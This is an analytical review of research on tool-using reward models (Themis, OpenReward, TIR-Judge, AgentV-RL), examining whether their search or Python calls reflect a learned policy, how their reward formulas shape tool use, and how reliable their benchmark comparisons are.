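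Li and colleagues stress that Themis also beat much larger language models, such as Gopher, which has 280 billion parameters and scored 29.5 percent. That comparison is less informative than the one with the Vicuna model, which had no tools and still beat Gopher, evidently because it was trained to tell good answers from bad ones.

TruthfulQA questions resemble the search examples in Themis's training data. In one printed example, the question is what CERN did in 2012. Themis searches Google for "Did CERN discover the Higgs boson in 2012?", reads that it did, and scores that option 6.96 and the others below −21. Most of TARA follows the same pattern of a short factual question followed by a search. The test is out-of-domain in that Li and colleagues didn't train on its questions, which also target misconceptions more than TARA's do. But a model that had memorized the call pattern would make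 the same search.

It's also unclear how much of the 6.1-point gain comes from searching. Themis did slightly worse than the tool-free model on TARA's own search questions, so a gain from search on less familiar questions would be surprising, though possible if misconceptions are unusually easy to correct by looking them up. Li and colleagues found a gain of similar size, from 68.0 to 73.3 percent, on trick questions translated from Chinese. These questions rely on puns and faulty logic, so a search engine would seem to be of little use. Part of the improvement on both tests may come from the written reasoning, which the baseline lacks.

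Li and colleagues also report that Themis uses Google Search more than other tools, and compare this to the way people look things up. But a model that had only memorized a pattern could show the same preference, since 29 percent of the training examples use Google Search. To tell the two apart, one would have to compare when Themis searches with how much searching helps.

### OpenReward's tools and training data

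Hu and colleagues designed OpenReward for long answers that depend on outside knowledge. They started from Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct, a newer open model of the same size as Vicuna-7B, and trained it with reinforcement learning instead of the imitation learning used for Themis. Their training set has about 27,000 pairs of answers, and the answers are on average about twelve times as long as those in TARA.

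The questions come from Wikipedia topics, scientific research and medicine. OpenReward can search for evidence in a 2018 copy of Wikipedia or in papers from arXiv, an online archive of scientific work. Its prompt assigns arXiv to research questions and Wikipedia to everyday ones, and there is no separate search tool for medicine.

Hu and colleagues produced the preference labels without human raters. They had a language model write a question about a document, then answer it twice, once with the document and once without. They labeled the answer written with the document as the better one.

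This method takes little effort and is usually sensible, but it makes the training task narrower than it looks. The label records which answer had access to a document. A Wikipedia search may well return that same document, so the tool is unusually helpful on these pairs. The wording of an answer can also reveal its label. In the appendix's example pair, one answer begins with a statement that the information provided doesn't cover the topic, so a judge could reject it without searching.

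OpenReward averages 91.3 percent on new questions from the three training domains. The closest comparison without tools is RM-R1, a reward model that reasons in writing before it judges. Hu and colleagues trained it further on the same data, which raised its average from 54.2 to 68.0 percent. The 23-point difference suggests that search matters a great deal here, but it also reflects the two models' different training methods. Hu and colleagues attribute part of RM-R1's lower score to its method.

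Much larger models scored unexpectedly low on the same questions. Without tools, DeepSeek-V3.1 agreed with the labels on only 33 percent of the 1,000 medical pairs and Gemini 2.5 Pro on 36 percent, far below the 50 percent expected from guessing. Both models therefore usually preferred the answer written without the document. Search tools raised their scores only to 34.0 and 42.4 percent.

One explanation is that capable models mistakenly prefer fluent answers that aren't based on a source. Another is that the answer written with the document is often no better for the reader, and OpenReward learned to recognize a feature of how Hu and colleagues built the pairs. If the second explanation is right, a large part of OpenReward's 91.3 percent would not carry over to benchmarks with human labels. Both could be partly true, and Hu and colleagues don't separate them.

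### A bonus for searching

OpenReward's reward for one judgment is

R = R_EM + sign(R_EM) · λ · R_tool.

R_EM is 1 if the verdict matches the label and 0 if it doesn't. R_tool is 1 if the model chose the correct tool and 0 otherwise. The sign term is 1 when R_EM is positive and 0 otherwise, so the tool bonus applies only to correct verdicts. Hu and colleagues set λ to 0.5 based on their ablations. A correct verdict with the correct tool therefore earns 1.5, a correct verdict without it earns 1, and a wrong verdict earns 0.

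Hu and colleagues do not explain, in the main text or the appendix, how they determined the "correct" tool for a training question. The simplest reading is that they used the pairing in the prompt, with arXiv as the correct choice for questions written from scientific papers and Wikipedia for the others. The bonus would then depend only on the question's domain. They describe a penalty for irrelevant calls and list −0.5 as the lowest possible reward in one variant, but their definition of R_tool contains no negative value.

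The formula makes it possible to work out what OpenReward had an incentive to learn. Let p0 again be the chance of a correct verdict without a call, and p1 the chance with a call to the correct tool. The expected reward is p0 without the call and 1.5 × p1 with it. Calling therefore earns more whenever

p1 > p0 / 1.5.

Suppose the model judges a pair correctly 90 percent of the time without searching, but only 65 percent of the time when it searches, because the results confuse it. The expected reward is 0.90 without the search and 0.975 with it, so training on this reward favours searching even though it lowers accuracy by 25 points. In the rule p1 − p0 > c, the bonus makes c negative.

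GRPO, the training algorithm, produces the same incentive on pairs that the model always judges correctly. Hu and colleagues sample five judgments of each pair. If all five are correct and two of them used the correct tool, search, the rewards are 1.5, 1.5, 1, 1 and 1, with a mean of 1.2 and a standard deviation of 0.245. The two judgments that used search get an advantage of about +1.2, and the other three get about −0.8. The update therefore makes searching more likely on this pair, even though the judgments without a search were also correct.

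The prompt also encourages the model, in capital letters, to search for evidence, and tells it to try a different query when one fails, up to two failed attempts. A model trained with this reward and prompt could easily learn to search on nearly every input, but Hu and colleagues don't report the call rate, which would show whether it did.

They added the bonus because, when they rewarded only correct verdicts, the model wrote shorter judgments, avoided the tools and predicted the verdict directly, which they call "lazy searching". Its accuracy on the training domains dropped noticeably. Zeng and colleagues saw the opposite effect on tool use in mathematics, where rewarding only correct answers made the models call tools more often. A likely reason is that a small model's first searches are clumsy and seldom improve the verdict, so training discourages them before the model learns to search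 well.

When the bonus was given regardless of the verdict, the model instead searched excessively in both training and testing, because it could be rewarded for using the correct tool even when its verdict was wrong. Doubling λ to 1 while still requiring a correct verdict for the bonus made less difference, with 86.9 percent accuracy against 89.6 percent for the standard version. Hu and colleagues report that this difference is not statistically significant and conclude that the exact weight matters little. But if accuracy was measured on all 2,000 test pairs, the 2.7-point gap would be more than two and a half standard errors, so a larger bonus may lower accuracy somewhat.

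How much the model searched therefore depended heavily on how Hu and colleagues set the reward. It may still have learned a general skill, since a small model may need a bonus to discover that searching is useful. But a general skill also requires holding back when a search brings no benefit, and the training offers no incentive to do that.

### OpenReward on PandaLM and RewardBench

Hu and colleagues test out-of-domain accuracy on two established benchmarks, PandaLM and RewardBench. PandaLM has human labels, as *JudgeLRM* (2025) notes. RewardBench covers ordinary chat, harder chat, safety and reasoning. OpenReward scored 79.4 percent on PandaLM and 77.7 percent on RewardBench. The strongest baseline, a tool-free reward model called RRM-7B, scored 77.7 percent on PandaLM and 78.5 percent on RewardBench.

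The two models score about equally. OpenReward's average is 0.4 points higher, and its RewardBench score is 0.9 points lower. Hu and colleagues count roughly 2,000 RewardBench items, so each model's RewardBench score has a standard error of about 0.9 points. OpenReward used far less training data, 27,000 pairs compared with 420,000, which Hu and colleagues present as a sign of better generalization.

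They offer two explanations for the result: training on long, knowledge-heavy answers taught the model careful reasoning that applies elsewhere, and access to tools made it better at reasoning from evidence. Only the second concerns the call policy, and the benchmark scores can't distinguish between their effects. *JudgeLRM* shows that the first could be enough to explain the result on PandaLM. Its model also started from Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct and learned to judge by reinforcement learning, but without tools. The model's gains over its starting point tended to be larger in PandaLM categories with more reasoning-heavy items, although the correlation was weak (0.20).

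Hu and colleagues also compared the models' training data with RewardBench. They turned training examples and RewardBench items into numerical vectors and plotted them in two dimensions, so that similar texts appear close together. The training data for RRM, RM-R1 and JudgeLRM overlapped heavily with RewardBench, while OpenReward's overlapped very little. They conclude that OpenReward's score comes from generalization, not from memorizing similar examples.

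The plot supports part of this. It makes it more credible that RewardBench is out-of-domain for OpenReward, and it suggests the other models had an advantage. A two-dimensional plot discards most of the information in the vectors, so groups that look separate or mixed may not be, but large differences in subject and style would probably show.

Accuracy on benchmarks far from the training data could still come from the base model, Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct, which could judge answers to some extent before Hu and colleagues trained it. They don't report the base model's score on either benchmark. *Pairwise Reference Alignment as a Model-Level Ordinal Observable* (2026) provides a rough substitute by testing the same base model on 5,120 RewardBench pairs. It counted a pair as correct if the model assigned the preferred answer a higher average log-probability per token, rather than having the model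 write a judgment. The base model got 77.1 percent, with a confidence interval from 75.9 to 78.2.

OpenReward's 77.7 percent lies inside that interval. The comparison is loose, because the scoring method is different and the larger number of pairs may mean a different mixture of tasks. The untrained model might also do better or worse if it had to write a judgment. Even so, the comparison shows that a model can score in the high seventies on RewardBench without training as a judge, let alone a transferable call policy. It also weakens the data-efficiency argument, since training on only 27,000 pairs is impressive only if that training produced the score.

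RewardBench also includes items that neither an old copy of Wikipedia nor a collection of scientific papers seems likely to help with, such as judging whether a refusal was appropriate or a program is correct. If searches change few verdicts, accuracy can't show whether the model chose its searches well. Hu and colleagues report only the overall score, so readers can't tell whether accuracy improved on the items where facts matter.

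### Conflicting scores for the same baseline

A more basic problem is that the RewardBench comparison uses a much lower score for RM-R1 than two other papers report. Hu and colleagues give 68.3 percent, more than nine points below OpenReward. *RM-R1* (2025), the model's own paper, reports 85.2 percent for the 7-billion-parameter version built on the same Qwen model. Xu and colleagues, who used it as a baseline for TIR-Judge, report the same score.

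| Reward model | Score in Hu and colleagues | Score in *RM-R1* | Score in Xu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenReward | 77.7% | | |
| RM-R1, 7B instruct version | 68.3% | 85.2% | 85.2% |
| RRM-7B | 78.5% | | 82.2% |
| JudgeLRM-7B | 74.5% | 75.2% | |

A gap of 17 points is far too large to be chance. Hu and colleagues write that they followed the official evaluation setup for each trained baseline. Their JudgeLRM score closely matches the one in *RM-R1*, so the problem may be specific to the RM-R1 model. That model sorts each question into a type, writes its own grading criteria and gives a verdict in a set format, so a different prompt or an error in reading the verdict could lower its score a lot. The two sources for 85.2 percent may not be independent, because Xu and colleagues' scores for RM-R1 on a second benchmark also match the original to the decimal.

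The choice of score changes the ranking. RM-R1 would average 79.0 percent with 85.2 percent on RewardBench and Hu and colleagues' own PandaLM score of 72.7 percent. RRM-7B would average 80.0 percent with Xu and colleagues' figure. OpenReward, at 78.5 percent, would drop from first place to third, behind two reward models that use no tools, though it would keep its advantage in training data over them.

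The conflict also affects the result on the training domains. The tool-free model that scored 68.0 percent there was a version of RM-R1, and if something in the evaluation lowered RM-R1's score on RewardBench, it may have lowered its scores on the other tests too. The 23-point gap would then overstate what search contributes, though it is large enough that some of it would probably remain if the evaluation were corrected.

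### One search outside the training domains

Hu and colleagues also applied OpenReward to UltraFeedback, a collection of varied prompts with several answers each. They print one of its judgments, on a question about how foreign influences have shaped Romania's cultural identity. Answer A is a narrative with specific examples, and B is a numbered list with little detail. OpenReward chose A, which Hu and colleagues count as correct, while RM-R1 chose B for its clear structure.

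OpenReward called a tool on this prompt, which came from outside its training set. But before searching, it had written that answer A was more detailed and gave concrete examples. It then searched Wikipedia for "foreign influences on Romanian culture", found material on Slavic influences that was consistent with A, and repeated its earlier reasons, so the search probably didn't change the verdict.

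Answer A contains the specific and rather doubtful claim that the traditional Romanian New Year's Eve dinner includes a dish called "ntbura", also known as "Sultan's soup". A search to test that claim would have been more useful than OpenReward's query, which covered only the general topic of the question. The query looks more like a routine search than an attempt to resolve a doubt about the answer, though one example can't show that OpenReward usually searches this way.

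Training on OpenReward's choices has small and mixed effects. Hu and colleagues used its choices on UltraFeedback to train a 7-billion-parameter model, which then averaged 48.0 percent on three sets of questions, compared with 47.1 percent for a model trained on RM-R1's choices and 45.9 percent without this training. One set, TriviaQA, tests general knowledge, where a judge with Wikipedia should have the clearest advantage. The model trained on OpenReward's choices scored 50.1 percent on it, no better than before this training and below the 51.5 percent of the model trained on RM-R1's choices. But with a 3-billion-parameter model, OpenReward's choices produced a better TriviaQA score than RM-R1's, 44.6 percent against 43.7 percent.

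Human raters were more favourable to OpenReward. Three volunteers rated judgments from all five of Hu and colleagues' test sets on a three-point scale, and gave OpenReward 2.83 for factual correctness and RM-R1 1.73. But three of the sets came from OpenReward's training domains, and the paper reports only combined ratings, so the other two sets, PandaLM and RewardBench, may have contributed little to the difference.

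### Tests that could settle it

The missing runs would be inexpensive. Li and colleagues released Themis's code, data and model, so another group could run it on TruthfulQA with the search tools disabled, then count its calls to them when they are enabled. If the score without the tools stayed near 36.8 percent, the gain over the Vicuna model would come from reasoning. If it fell towards 30.7 percent, the gain would come from the searches, but a matching run of the untrained Vicuna-7B would still be needed to show that training had taught the model to use them. Hu and colleagues have also released their code. For OpenReward, the most useful addition would be PandaLM and RewardBench scores for the copy of RM-R1 that they trained on their own data, since they report its scores only on the training domains.

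A benchmark with more factual disputes, such as *RewardBench 2* (2025), would also help. Its separate set of factuality items is particularly hard for the best existing reward models, which leaves a search tool more room to improve verdicts. Scores on the benchmark as a whole are also much lower than on the original RewardBench. Its mathematics and instruction-following items provide many chances to test whether a search-trained model refrains from unnecessary searches. Hu and colleagues don't report results on it, and Themis predates it.

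## Experiments that vary the training mixture or remove the tool

The benchmark scores of Themis and OpenReward combine the effects of tool use, reasoning, training data and base model. Xu and colleagues separated some of these effects in two experiments on TIR-Judge. They trained copies of the model each on one kind of task, and another copy without its Python interpreter. The results are good evidence that the interpreter improves verdicts on mathematics and instruction following, but much weaker evidence of transfer, because the full training set covered nearly every kind of task in the tests.

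### Training data sorted by domain

TIR-Judge has 4-billion and 8-billion-parameter versions. Both started from Qwen3 models with the extended reasoning mode switched off, and Python is their only tool. The training set has 26,361 examples, in which the model scores a single answer, chooses between two, or picks the best of several.

| Domain | Examples | Reward for a correct verdict after an error-free call |
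|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 8,036 | 1 |
| Code | 6,472 | 1 |
| General reasoning | 3,590 | 1 |
| Instruction following | 3,263 | 1 |
| Helpfulness | 4,000 | 0.1 |
| Safety | 1,000 | 0.1 |

Xu and colleagues labeled some of this data in a way that makes Python unusually useful. For instruction following, they took prompts whose constraints a program can check, had several open models answer them, and ran the checking programs to see which answers complied. A reward model that writes and runs the same program gets exactly the same label.

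### What a call earns

The reward for one judgment, as Xu and colleagues define it, is

R = R_c × (0.1 + 0.9 · 1[R_t = 1 and R_f = 1]).

R_c is 1 for a correct verdict and 0 for a wrong one. R_t is 1 if all the code ran without errors and the model made at most three calls. R_f is 1 if the output has the right format and, on helpfulness and safety prompts, the model made no calls. The term 1[…] is 1 when both conditions hold and 0 otherwise, so the reward for a correct verdict is either 1 or 0.1.

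On about four fifths of the data, this reward comes close to the ideal rule. Let e be the chance that the model's code runs without errors, and assume it doesn't depend on whether the verdict is right. The expected reward is p1 × (0.1 + 0.9e) with a call and p0 without one. With e = 0.95 and p1 = 0.90, calling is worthwhile whenever p0 is below 0.86, which amounts to a penalty c of about 0.04. This penalty shrinks as the model learns to write code that runs without errors more often. OpenReward's bonus, by contrast, made c negative.

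On helpfulness and safety prompts, a tool call has an expected reward of only 0.1 × p1, so it is worthwhile only if p0 is less than a tenth of p1. This is almost never the case, because a guess between two answers is right half the time. Suppose a user asks for friendly advice in exactly 100 words, and the model picks the better answer 55 percent of the time by reading and 95 percent of the time by counting the words with a tool. The expected reward is 0.095 for counting and 0.55 for reading.

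The training algorithm, a variant of GRPO called DAPO, compares eight judgments of the same prompt. For example, if four judgments of a helpfulness prompt are correct and two of those four used Python, the two correct judgments without Python each get a reward of 1, the two with Python get 0.1, and the four incorrect ones get 0. The mean reward is 0.275 and the standard deviation is 0.42. The correct judgments that used Python therefore get an advantage of about −0.42, so the update makes them less likely.

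DAPO also skips any prompt on which all eight judgments are correct or all are wrong. A model that always judges easy sums correctly therefore learns nothing from those sums about whether its calls were necessary. TIR-Judge-Zero, the version trained without a teacher model, learns this in a separate step. Between rounds of reinforcement learning, the model writes four judgments of each prompt. Xu and colleagues discard the faulty ones and train the model to imitate the correct judgment with the fewest calls.

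This step comes closer than any other part of the training to teaching a general skill, because it depends on what the model can do on the individual item. But it can also discourage useful calls. If two of the four judgments are made without the call, by guessing between two answers, the chance that at least one is right is 75 percent. The correct guess then replaces any judgment that reached the verdict by checking.

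### Prompts with and without Python

TIR-Judge's main prompt tells the model that it may use Python and lists good uses for it, such as counting words, checking capitalization, verifying calculations and running test cases. The appendix also contains prompts that don't mention Python. They ask whether an answer is correct "while being harmless", and most tell the model to reason in text before deciding.

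Xu and colleagues don't state which domains get the prompts without Python, in training or in testing. These prompts mention harmlessness, which suggests that they are used for the safety data and perhaps the helpfulness data. They may instead be for the text-only copies of the model, although it would be odd to mention harmlessness to a model that is judging arithmetic.

This difference affects how to interpret TIR-Judge's scores on chat and safety. If the model did not have Python available for those prompts, it had no decision to make, and the scores don't measure when it would call the tool. If it received the main prompt, it had to decide, but during training the source of each prompt had determined whether a call could earn the full reward. In both cases, the designers made part of the decision when they sorted the datasets into domains. A developer who uses TIR-Judge on unsorted requests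 does not have those domain labels.

### Training on one domain at a time

Xu and colleagues trained four versions of the 8-billion-parameter TIR-Judge-Zero, each on only one kind of data: instruction following, code, reasoning, or helpfulness and safety. They compared these with the version trained on the full mixture, using seven test sets. Five came from PPE Correctness, a benchmark of answers that are objectively right or wrong, and the other two were the chat and safety parts of RM-Bench, which tests whether reward models notice subtle errors.

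Xu and colleagues found that training only on chat or only on reasoning transferred poorly to the other tasks, while training on the full mixture generalized better. They attribute this to the single-domain models seeing too few prompts that call for tools to fully learn tool calling. They describe these results in words and plot them in a bar chart without printed values.

The chat result was almost certain in advance, because every call on every prompt in that run cut the reward by nine tenths, giving the copy a strong incentive never to use Python. Its poor accuracy on mathematics can't show whether a learned habit of calling the tool transfers, since the training discouraged that habit from the start.

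Their explanation fits the reasoning result less well. If that copy trained on both mathematics and general reasoning, its training set was 44 percent of the full data, all of it with tool calls allowed. The model may still have seldom called Python, perhaps because it could work through most problems in prose. The call rate would show whether that happened, but Xu and colleagues don't report it for any version of TIR-Judge.

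Some of the full mixture's advantage could also come from having five to eight times as many examples as the single-domain training sets. It has 26,361, compared with 5,000 for helpfulness and safety together and 3,263 for instruction following. Xu and colleagues don't report a mixed training set of the same size as the single-domain ones, so they don't rule this out.

The copies trained only on instruction following or only on code are the most interesting for studying transfer, because they have to judge tasks they weren't trained on. For example, a model that learned to count words with Python has to judge mathematics. Xu and colleagues plot these results but don't discuss them.

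### Training without the interpreter

In the second experiment, Xu and colleagues disabled code execution during reinforcement learning but kept the training data the same. After one round of training, they compared this text-only version with a tool-using version on the same seven test sets. The tool-using version was consistently more accurate on reasoning and instruction following, while the text-only version was slightly better on chat and safety. These results also appear in a bar chart without printed values.

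The text-only copy of TIR-Judge could learn other ways of judging throughout training, but it still did worse than TIR-Judge where Python could help. This makes it credible that the interpreter accounts for part of TIR-Judge's accuracy. Themis and OpenReward don't have an equally good control.

The control doesn't show how well the model chooses when to call Python, because a model that called it on every item could get the same gain on mathematics. The small loss on chat and safety has several possible causes. The tool-using copy may have made needless calls, or the mention of Python in its prompt may have changed its answers even without a call. Call counts are available for Zhang and colleagues' mathematics verifier, which made an average of 1.60 calls before correct verdicts and 1.34 before wrong ones. This difference doesn't prove that the calls helped, since the items with more calls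 may have been easier to check.

Some of TIR-Judge's improvement didn't need Python. On the safety part of RM-Bench, the untrained 8-billion-parameter model scored 88.6 percent without the tool, and TIR-Judge-Zero scored 93.9. Training had penalized tool calls on safety prompts, so this 5.3-point gain probably came from generally better judgment. The gains on code and mathematics, 7.4 and 9.0 points, are larger, but not by enough to credit them mainly to the interpreter.

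Comparisons with other reward models also have to account for the base model. You and colleagues report that TIR-Judge scores 83.7 percent on RM-Bench, compared with 73.9 percent for the best of three text-only reward models, and they identify it as the only tool-using or multi-agent system with a clear advantage on that benchmark. But its base model, Qwen3-8B, already scored 77.9 percent without Python before training, which accounts for about four points of the ten-point gap.

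You and colleagues also conclude that text-only models match or slightly beat TIR-Judge on JudgeBench, but the 66.7 percent they list for TIR-Judge seems to be a copying error. The overall score and all four subscores match Xu and colleagues' results for a 4-billion-parameter version that scores answers one at a time. The 8-billion-parameter version, which You and colleagues used for the other two benchmarks, scored 72.0 percent when comparing pairs of answers, ahead of the best text-only model's 67.7. Its untrained base model scored 67.5.

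### When Python makes an untrained judge worse

Xu and colleagues also tested tool use without training, by giving the original Qwen3 models the same interpreter. On IFBench, the set of answer pairs that Peng and colleagues built around length, format and style constraints, accuracy fell in every configuration:

| Model and task | Untrained, no tool | Untrained, with Python | TIR-Judge-Zero, with Python |
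|---|---|---|---|
| 8B, choosing between two answers | 61.3% | 52.5% | 68.9% |
| 8B, scoring one answer at a time | 55.9% | 27.1% | 66.8% |
| 4B, choosing between two answers | 62.2% | 59.2% | 70.3% |
| 4B, scoring one answer at a time | 56.2% | 44.1% | 65.9% |

The apparent benefit of training depends heavily on the baseline. In the first row, TIR-Judge-Zero scored 16.4 points higher than the untrained model with Python, but only 7.6 points higher than the untrained model without Python. The smaller gain is more relevant to a developer who wants a good judge.

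To calculate the learned tool benefit, one would also need the trained model's accuracy with Python switched off. Xu and colleagues don't report it, and IFBench isn't among the test sets in their text-only control. If x stands for the missing score, then for the first row

learned tool benefit = (68.9 − x) − (52.5 − 61.3) = 77.7 − x.

The benefit is almost certainly positive, because it would be negative only if x were above 77.7, and no model in the paper scored above 75 on IFBench. But it may come entirely from harm that training removed. If x were 68.9, the benefit would be 8.8 points, even though the trained model would judge equally well without Python. The interpreter helps the trained model only if x is below 68.9. This possibility is worth taking seriously because Ma and colleagues found that training mainly removed harm in their image models.

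The 8.8-point drop is also somewhat uncertain. IFBench has only 444 pairs, so each score has a standard error of a little over two points. Scores also depend on the order of the two answers. When Xu and colleagues reversed it, the untrained model with Python rose from 52.5 to 57.4 percent, while TIR-Judge-Zero fell only from 68.9 to 67.4. They do not report a reversed-order score for the untrained model without Python. Still, the drop appears in all four rows, so chance is unlikely to explain the whole pattern.

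Syntax errors explain little of the drop. Xu and colleagues found them at a rate of 4.95 percent in the untrained 8-billion-parameter model and 1.20 percent in TIR-Judge-Zero. These rates exclude programs that run without errors but check the wrong thing. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) gives a related example from task-solving, in which access to Python led Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct to take an inefficient and incorrect approach to a competition problem.

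The prompt may also be partly responsible. TIR-Judge's prompts for choosing between two answers tell the model to reason in text first when they don't offer Python, but not when they do. If Xu and colleagues used these prompts for the untrained models, the runs with Python lacked a helpful instruction that the other runs had. Xu and colleagues also ran their base models with reasoning mode off, so a result from models that operate a computer may be relevant. In *Screenshots or Tools?* (2026), extra tools raised the success rate of a reasoning model but lowered that of a non-reasoning model, which tended not to consider whether to use a tool.

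Python helped the untrained 8-billion-parameter model on one important task, the mathematics part of PPE Correctness, where its accuracy in choosing between two answers rose from 80.2 to 85.2 percent. TIR-Judge-Zero reached 94.0 percent. So the model could already make some useful tool calls on mathematics before the training.

Xu and colleagues cite IFBench as evidence of strong generalization because it contains many constraints that a program can't verify, whereas code can check most of the instruction-following training data. But TIR-Judge-Zero improved on the untrained, tool-free model by only 7.6 points on IFBench, compared with 22.4 points on the IFEval part of PPE Correctness, which uses familiar, checkable constraints. The difference could arise because Python helps on fewer IFBench items or because the call policy works less well on new constraints. Separate scores for checkable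 and uncheckable constraints could help distinguish these explanations. Any improvement on uncheckable constraints would have to come from better reading or from avoiding pointless code.

### What a Python interpreter can check

The results on RewardBench 2, where a judge picks the best of several answers, vary a great deal between subjects:

| Judge | Factual items | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|
| TIR-Judge-Zero 8B | 64.8% | 84.1% |
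| TIR-Judge-Zero 4B | 59.3% | 86.4% |
| TIR-Judge-Distill 8B | 63.8% | 72.7% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 82.7% | 74.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 65.7% | 81.1% |

TIR-Judge-Zero 8B beat Claude Opus 4, a much more capable general model, by 9.2 points on mathematics but trailed it by 17.9 points on factual items. An obvious explanation is that a Python interpreter can redo a calculation, count words, compare dates or run a test case, but it can't find out who won an election or whether a medicine is safe in pregnancy unless the program has access to a source that contains the answer. Python is therefore almost no help in checking most factual items, and the best policy for those items is not to call it.

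A low factual score therefore probably reflects how little an 8-billion-parameter model knows, and is not evidence of a bad call policy. The 4-billion-parameter version scored 5.5 points lower still. Of the paper's tests, the factual items are probably the furthest from the training domains, none of which is devoted to factual claims. But they are also where this tool can help least, so they provide little evidence about whether useful calls transfer.

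The tool may not explain all of the lead in mathematics. TIR-Judge-Distill, which learned from Gemini's judgments before reinforcement learning, has the same interpreter but scored 11.4 points lower than TIR-Judge-Zero at the same size. Gemini 2.5 Flash also did well on mathematics and poorly on facts. The comparison includes neither the untrained Qwen3 models nor a version of TIR-Judge without Python, so it can't show how much of the lead came from calling the interpreter.

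### Learning when to call, or learning more domains

Xu and colleagues take the mixture experiment as support for their design. They say that a model trained on tasks with and without tools learns when a call helps and when reasoning is enough. *Awakening the Sleeping Agent* (2026) provides some independent support for including both kinds of task. In that study, a theorem-proving model trained only on examples with tool calls remained poor at recognizing requests that no tool suited. The paper suggests that examples without calls are probably needed to correct this.

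But the full training mixture may have an advantage simply because it includes something similar to each of the seven test sets. A model could learn to call Python for mathematics, code and explicit constraints, and never for chat and safety, without estimating whether a call would help on any particular item. The best-of-n results, which Xu and colleagues present as evidence that TIR-Judge is "readily transferable", have the same limitation, since they cover competition mathematics, code and instruction following.

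One failure in the appendix looks more like habitual tool use than a judgment that the tool would help. The prompt asked for exactly 150 words in a numbered list, with a capital letter at the start of each item. TIR-Judge-Zero wrote a program that correctly counted 147 words, but its pattern for list items didn't allow for the asterisks that marked bold text. The program found no list items in an answer that had seven, and the model gave the answer the lowest score. Xu and colleagues comment that counting the items without code would have been simpler and more reliable. Python was well suited to counting the words but not to checking the list, although both were explicit constraints in the same prompt.

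The two explanations lead to different predictions on items that look like one domain but need the treatment of another:

| Item | Model that estimates the benefit | Model with a rule for each domain |
|---|---|---|
| Friendly advice with a strict word limit | Counts with Python | Makes no call, as for other chat |
| A proof that misuses a definition but contains no arithmetic | Makes no call | Calls Python, as for other mathematics |
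| A request for exactly three short tips | Makes no call | Calls Python, as for other constraints |
| A medicine dose calculated from body weight | Calculates with Python | Depends on which domain it resembles |

The advice item needs another control because training penalized tool calls on such prompts. The model might have learned not to call the tool even when it could detect that a call would help. Training a second copy without that penalty would show how much the penalty reduced calls.

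A broader test would leave one domain out of training. For example, researchers could train TIR-Judge on everything except code, and measure on code how often it calls Python and how much each kind of call helps. Varying the number of training domains while keeping the number of examples fixed would show whether training on more domains improves calls in the missing one. Researchers could also group the items by how often the model judges them correctly without tools, as Zeng and colleagues did with mathematics problems, to see whether it calls Python on the right items.

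A different reward could also make the model less likely to learn the rule for each domain. *LocalAgent* (2026) describes a model that can call a separate verifier. To label each training item, the method tests the base model with and without the verifier's output. If the base model is right only with the output, a valid call earns a bonus and skipping the call incurs a penalty. If it is right without the output, a call incurs a small penalty and skipping it earns the bonus. Some items of both kinds are labeled "uncertain" instead, so that the model doesn't learn too sharp a boundary.

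These labels track the benefit of checking much more closely than TIR-Judge's domain labels do. Two chat prompts can receive opposite labels if one contains a word limit that the model can't check alone. However, the labels describe the base model, so they become outdated as training improves its unaided judgment. They also require two runs of the model per item, though this takes little compute compared with the reinforcement learning itself. Applying them to TIR-Judge's helpfulness and safety prompts would remove the rule against calls there and leave the rest of the training unchanged.

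## Tests with a tool absent from training

TIR-Judge used the same Python interpreter in training and in every test, so its results can't show whether a reward model can use a tool it wasn't trained with. The closest thing to such a test is Zhang and colleagues' evaluation of AgentV-RL, a mathematics verifier they trained with Python as its only tool. They gave it web search and had it judge answers to general-knowledge questions. It judged 66.0 percent correctly, compared with 40.0 percent for its base model. But the base model apparently had no web search, so much of the gain may come from access to search.

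Developers have a practical reason to want policies that transfer to tools absent from training. You et al. catalogued the tools used by 34 judges and found that code execution and search were the most common.

### How AgentV-RL checks a solution

AgentV-RL started from Qwen3-4B. For training data, Zhang and colleagues took problems from three public mathematics collections, sampled eight solutions to each, and dropped the problems whose solutions were all right or all wrong. They first trained the verifier to imitate about 15,000 model-written verifications with correct verdicts, then used reinforcement learning on another 50,000 samples.

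The model checks every solution twice. The forward pass goes from the premises to the conclusion and tests whether each step follows from the one before. The backward pass starts at the final answer and works out what would have to be true for it to hold, which can expose a solution that reads smoothly but ignores one of the problem's conditions. In both passes, the model writes a plan, works through it step by step with at most three Python calls, and gives a verdict of true or false.

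In one printed example, a solution had multiplied out two polynomials incorrectly and concluded that a + b = 5/2. The backward pass redid the expansion by hand, found that two coefficients differed, and made one Python call to confirm its version. It then found that the solution's value for b violated another equation, and rejected the answer. The printed forward pass, on a different problem, made no tool calls. It calculated by hand that the roots of an equation don't add up to zero, although the solution had claimed they did.

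On mathematics, AgentV-RL averaged 1.6 Python calls per verification, with 0.9 in the forward pass and 0.7 in the backward pass. The median was one call for correct verdicts and zero for wrong ones, so at least half of its wrong verdicts involved no call, and it had not learned to call Python on everything. These figures don't show whether it called Python on the solutions where a calculation would have helped most.

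### From mathematics to code and general knowledge

Zhang and colleagues tested the AgentV-RL verifier on two benchmarks outside mathematics. LiveCodeBench contains competitive programming problems, and the verifier could run Python to judge the programs. This task was new, but the verifier had used Python in training. HotpotQA contains questions that require facts from more than one document, such as which of two film directors was born first. The verifier had web search for these questions, so both the task and the tool were new.

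Another model, Qwen3-8B, wrote the answers. The verifier didn't see the reference answer and had to decide whether each one was correct.

| Verifier | LiveCodeBench | HotpotQA |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, the base model | 57.14% | 40.00% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 58.29% | 40.67% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 64.57% | 52.05% |
| Mistral-Small-24B-Instruct | 50.30% | 63.00% |
| AgentV-RL, 4B | 70.86% | 66.00% |

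The HotpotQA test used 150 randomly chosen questions. With one answer per question, AgentV-RL's score has a standard error of √(0.66 × 0.34/150) = 0.039, or 3.9 percentage points. Its 26-point lead over the base model is 4.7 times the standard error of the difference, so it is very unlikely to be due to chance. Its 3-point lead over Mistral-Small is about half the standard error of the difference. An 80 percent chance of detecting a true difference of that size would require roughly 4,000 answers per model.

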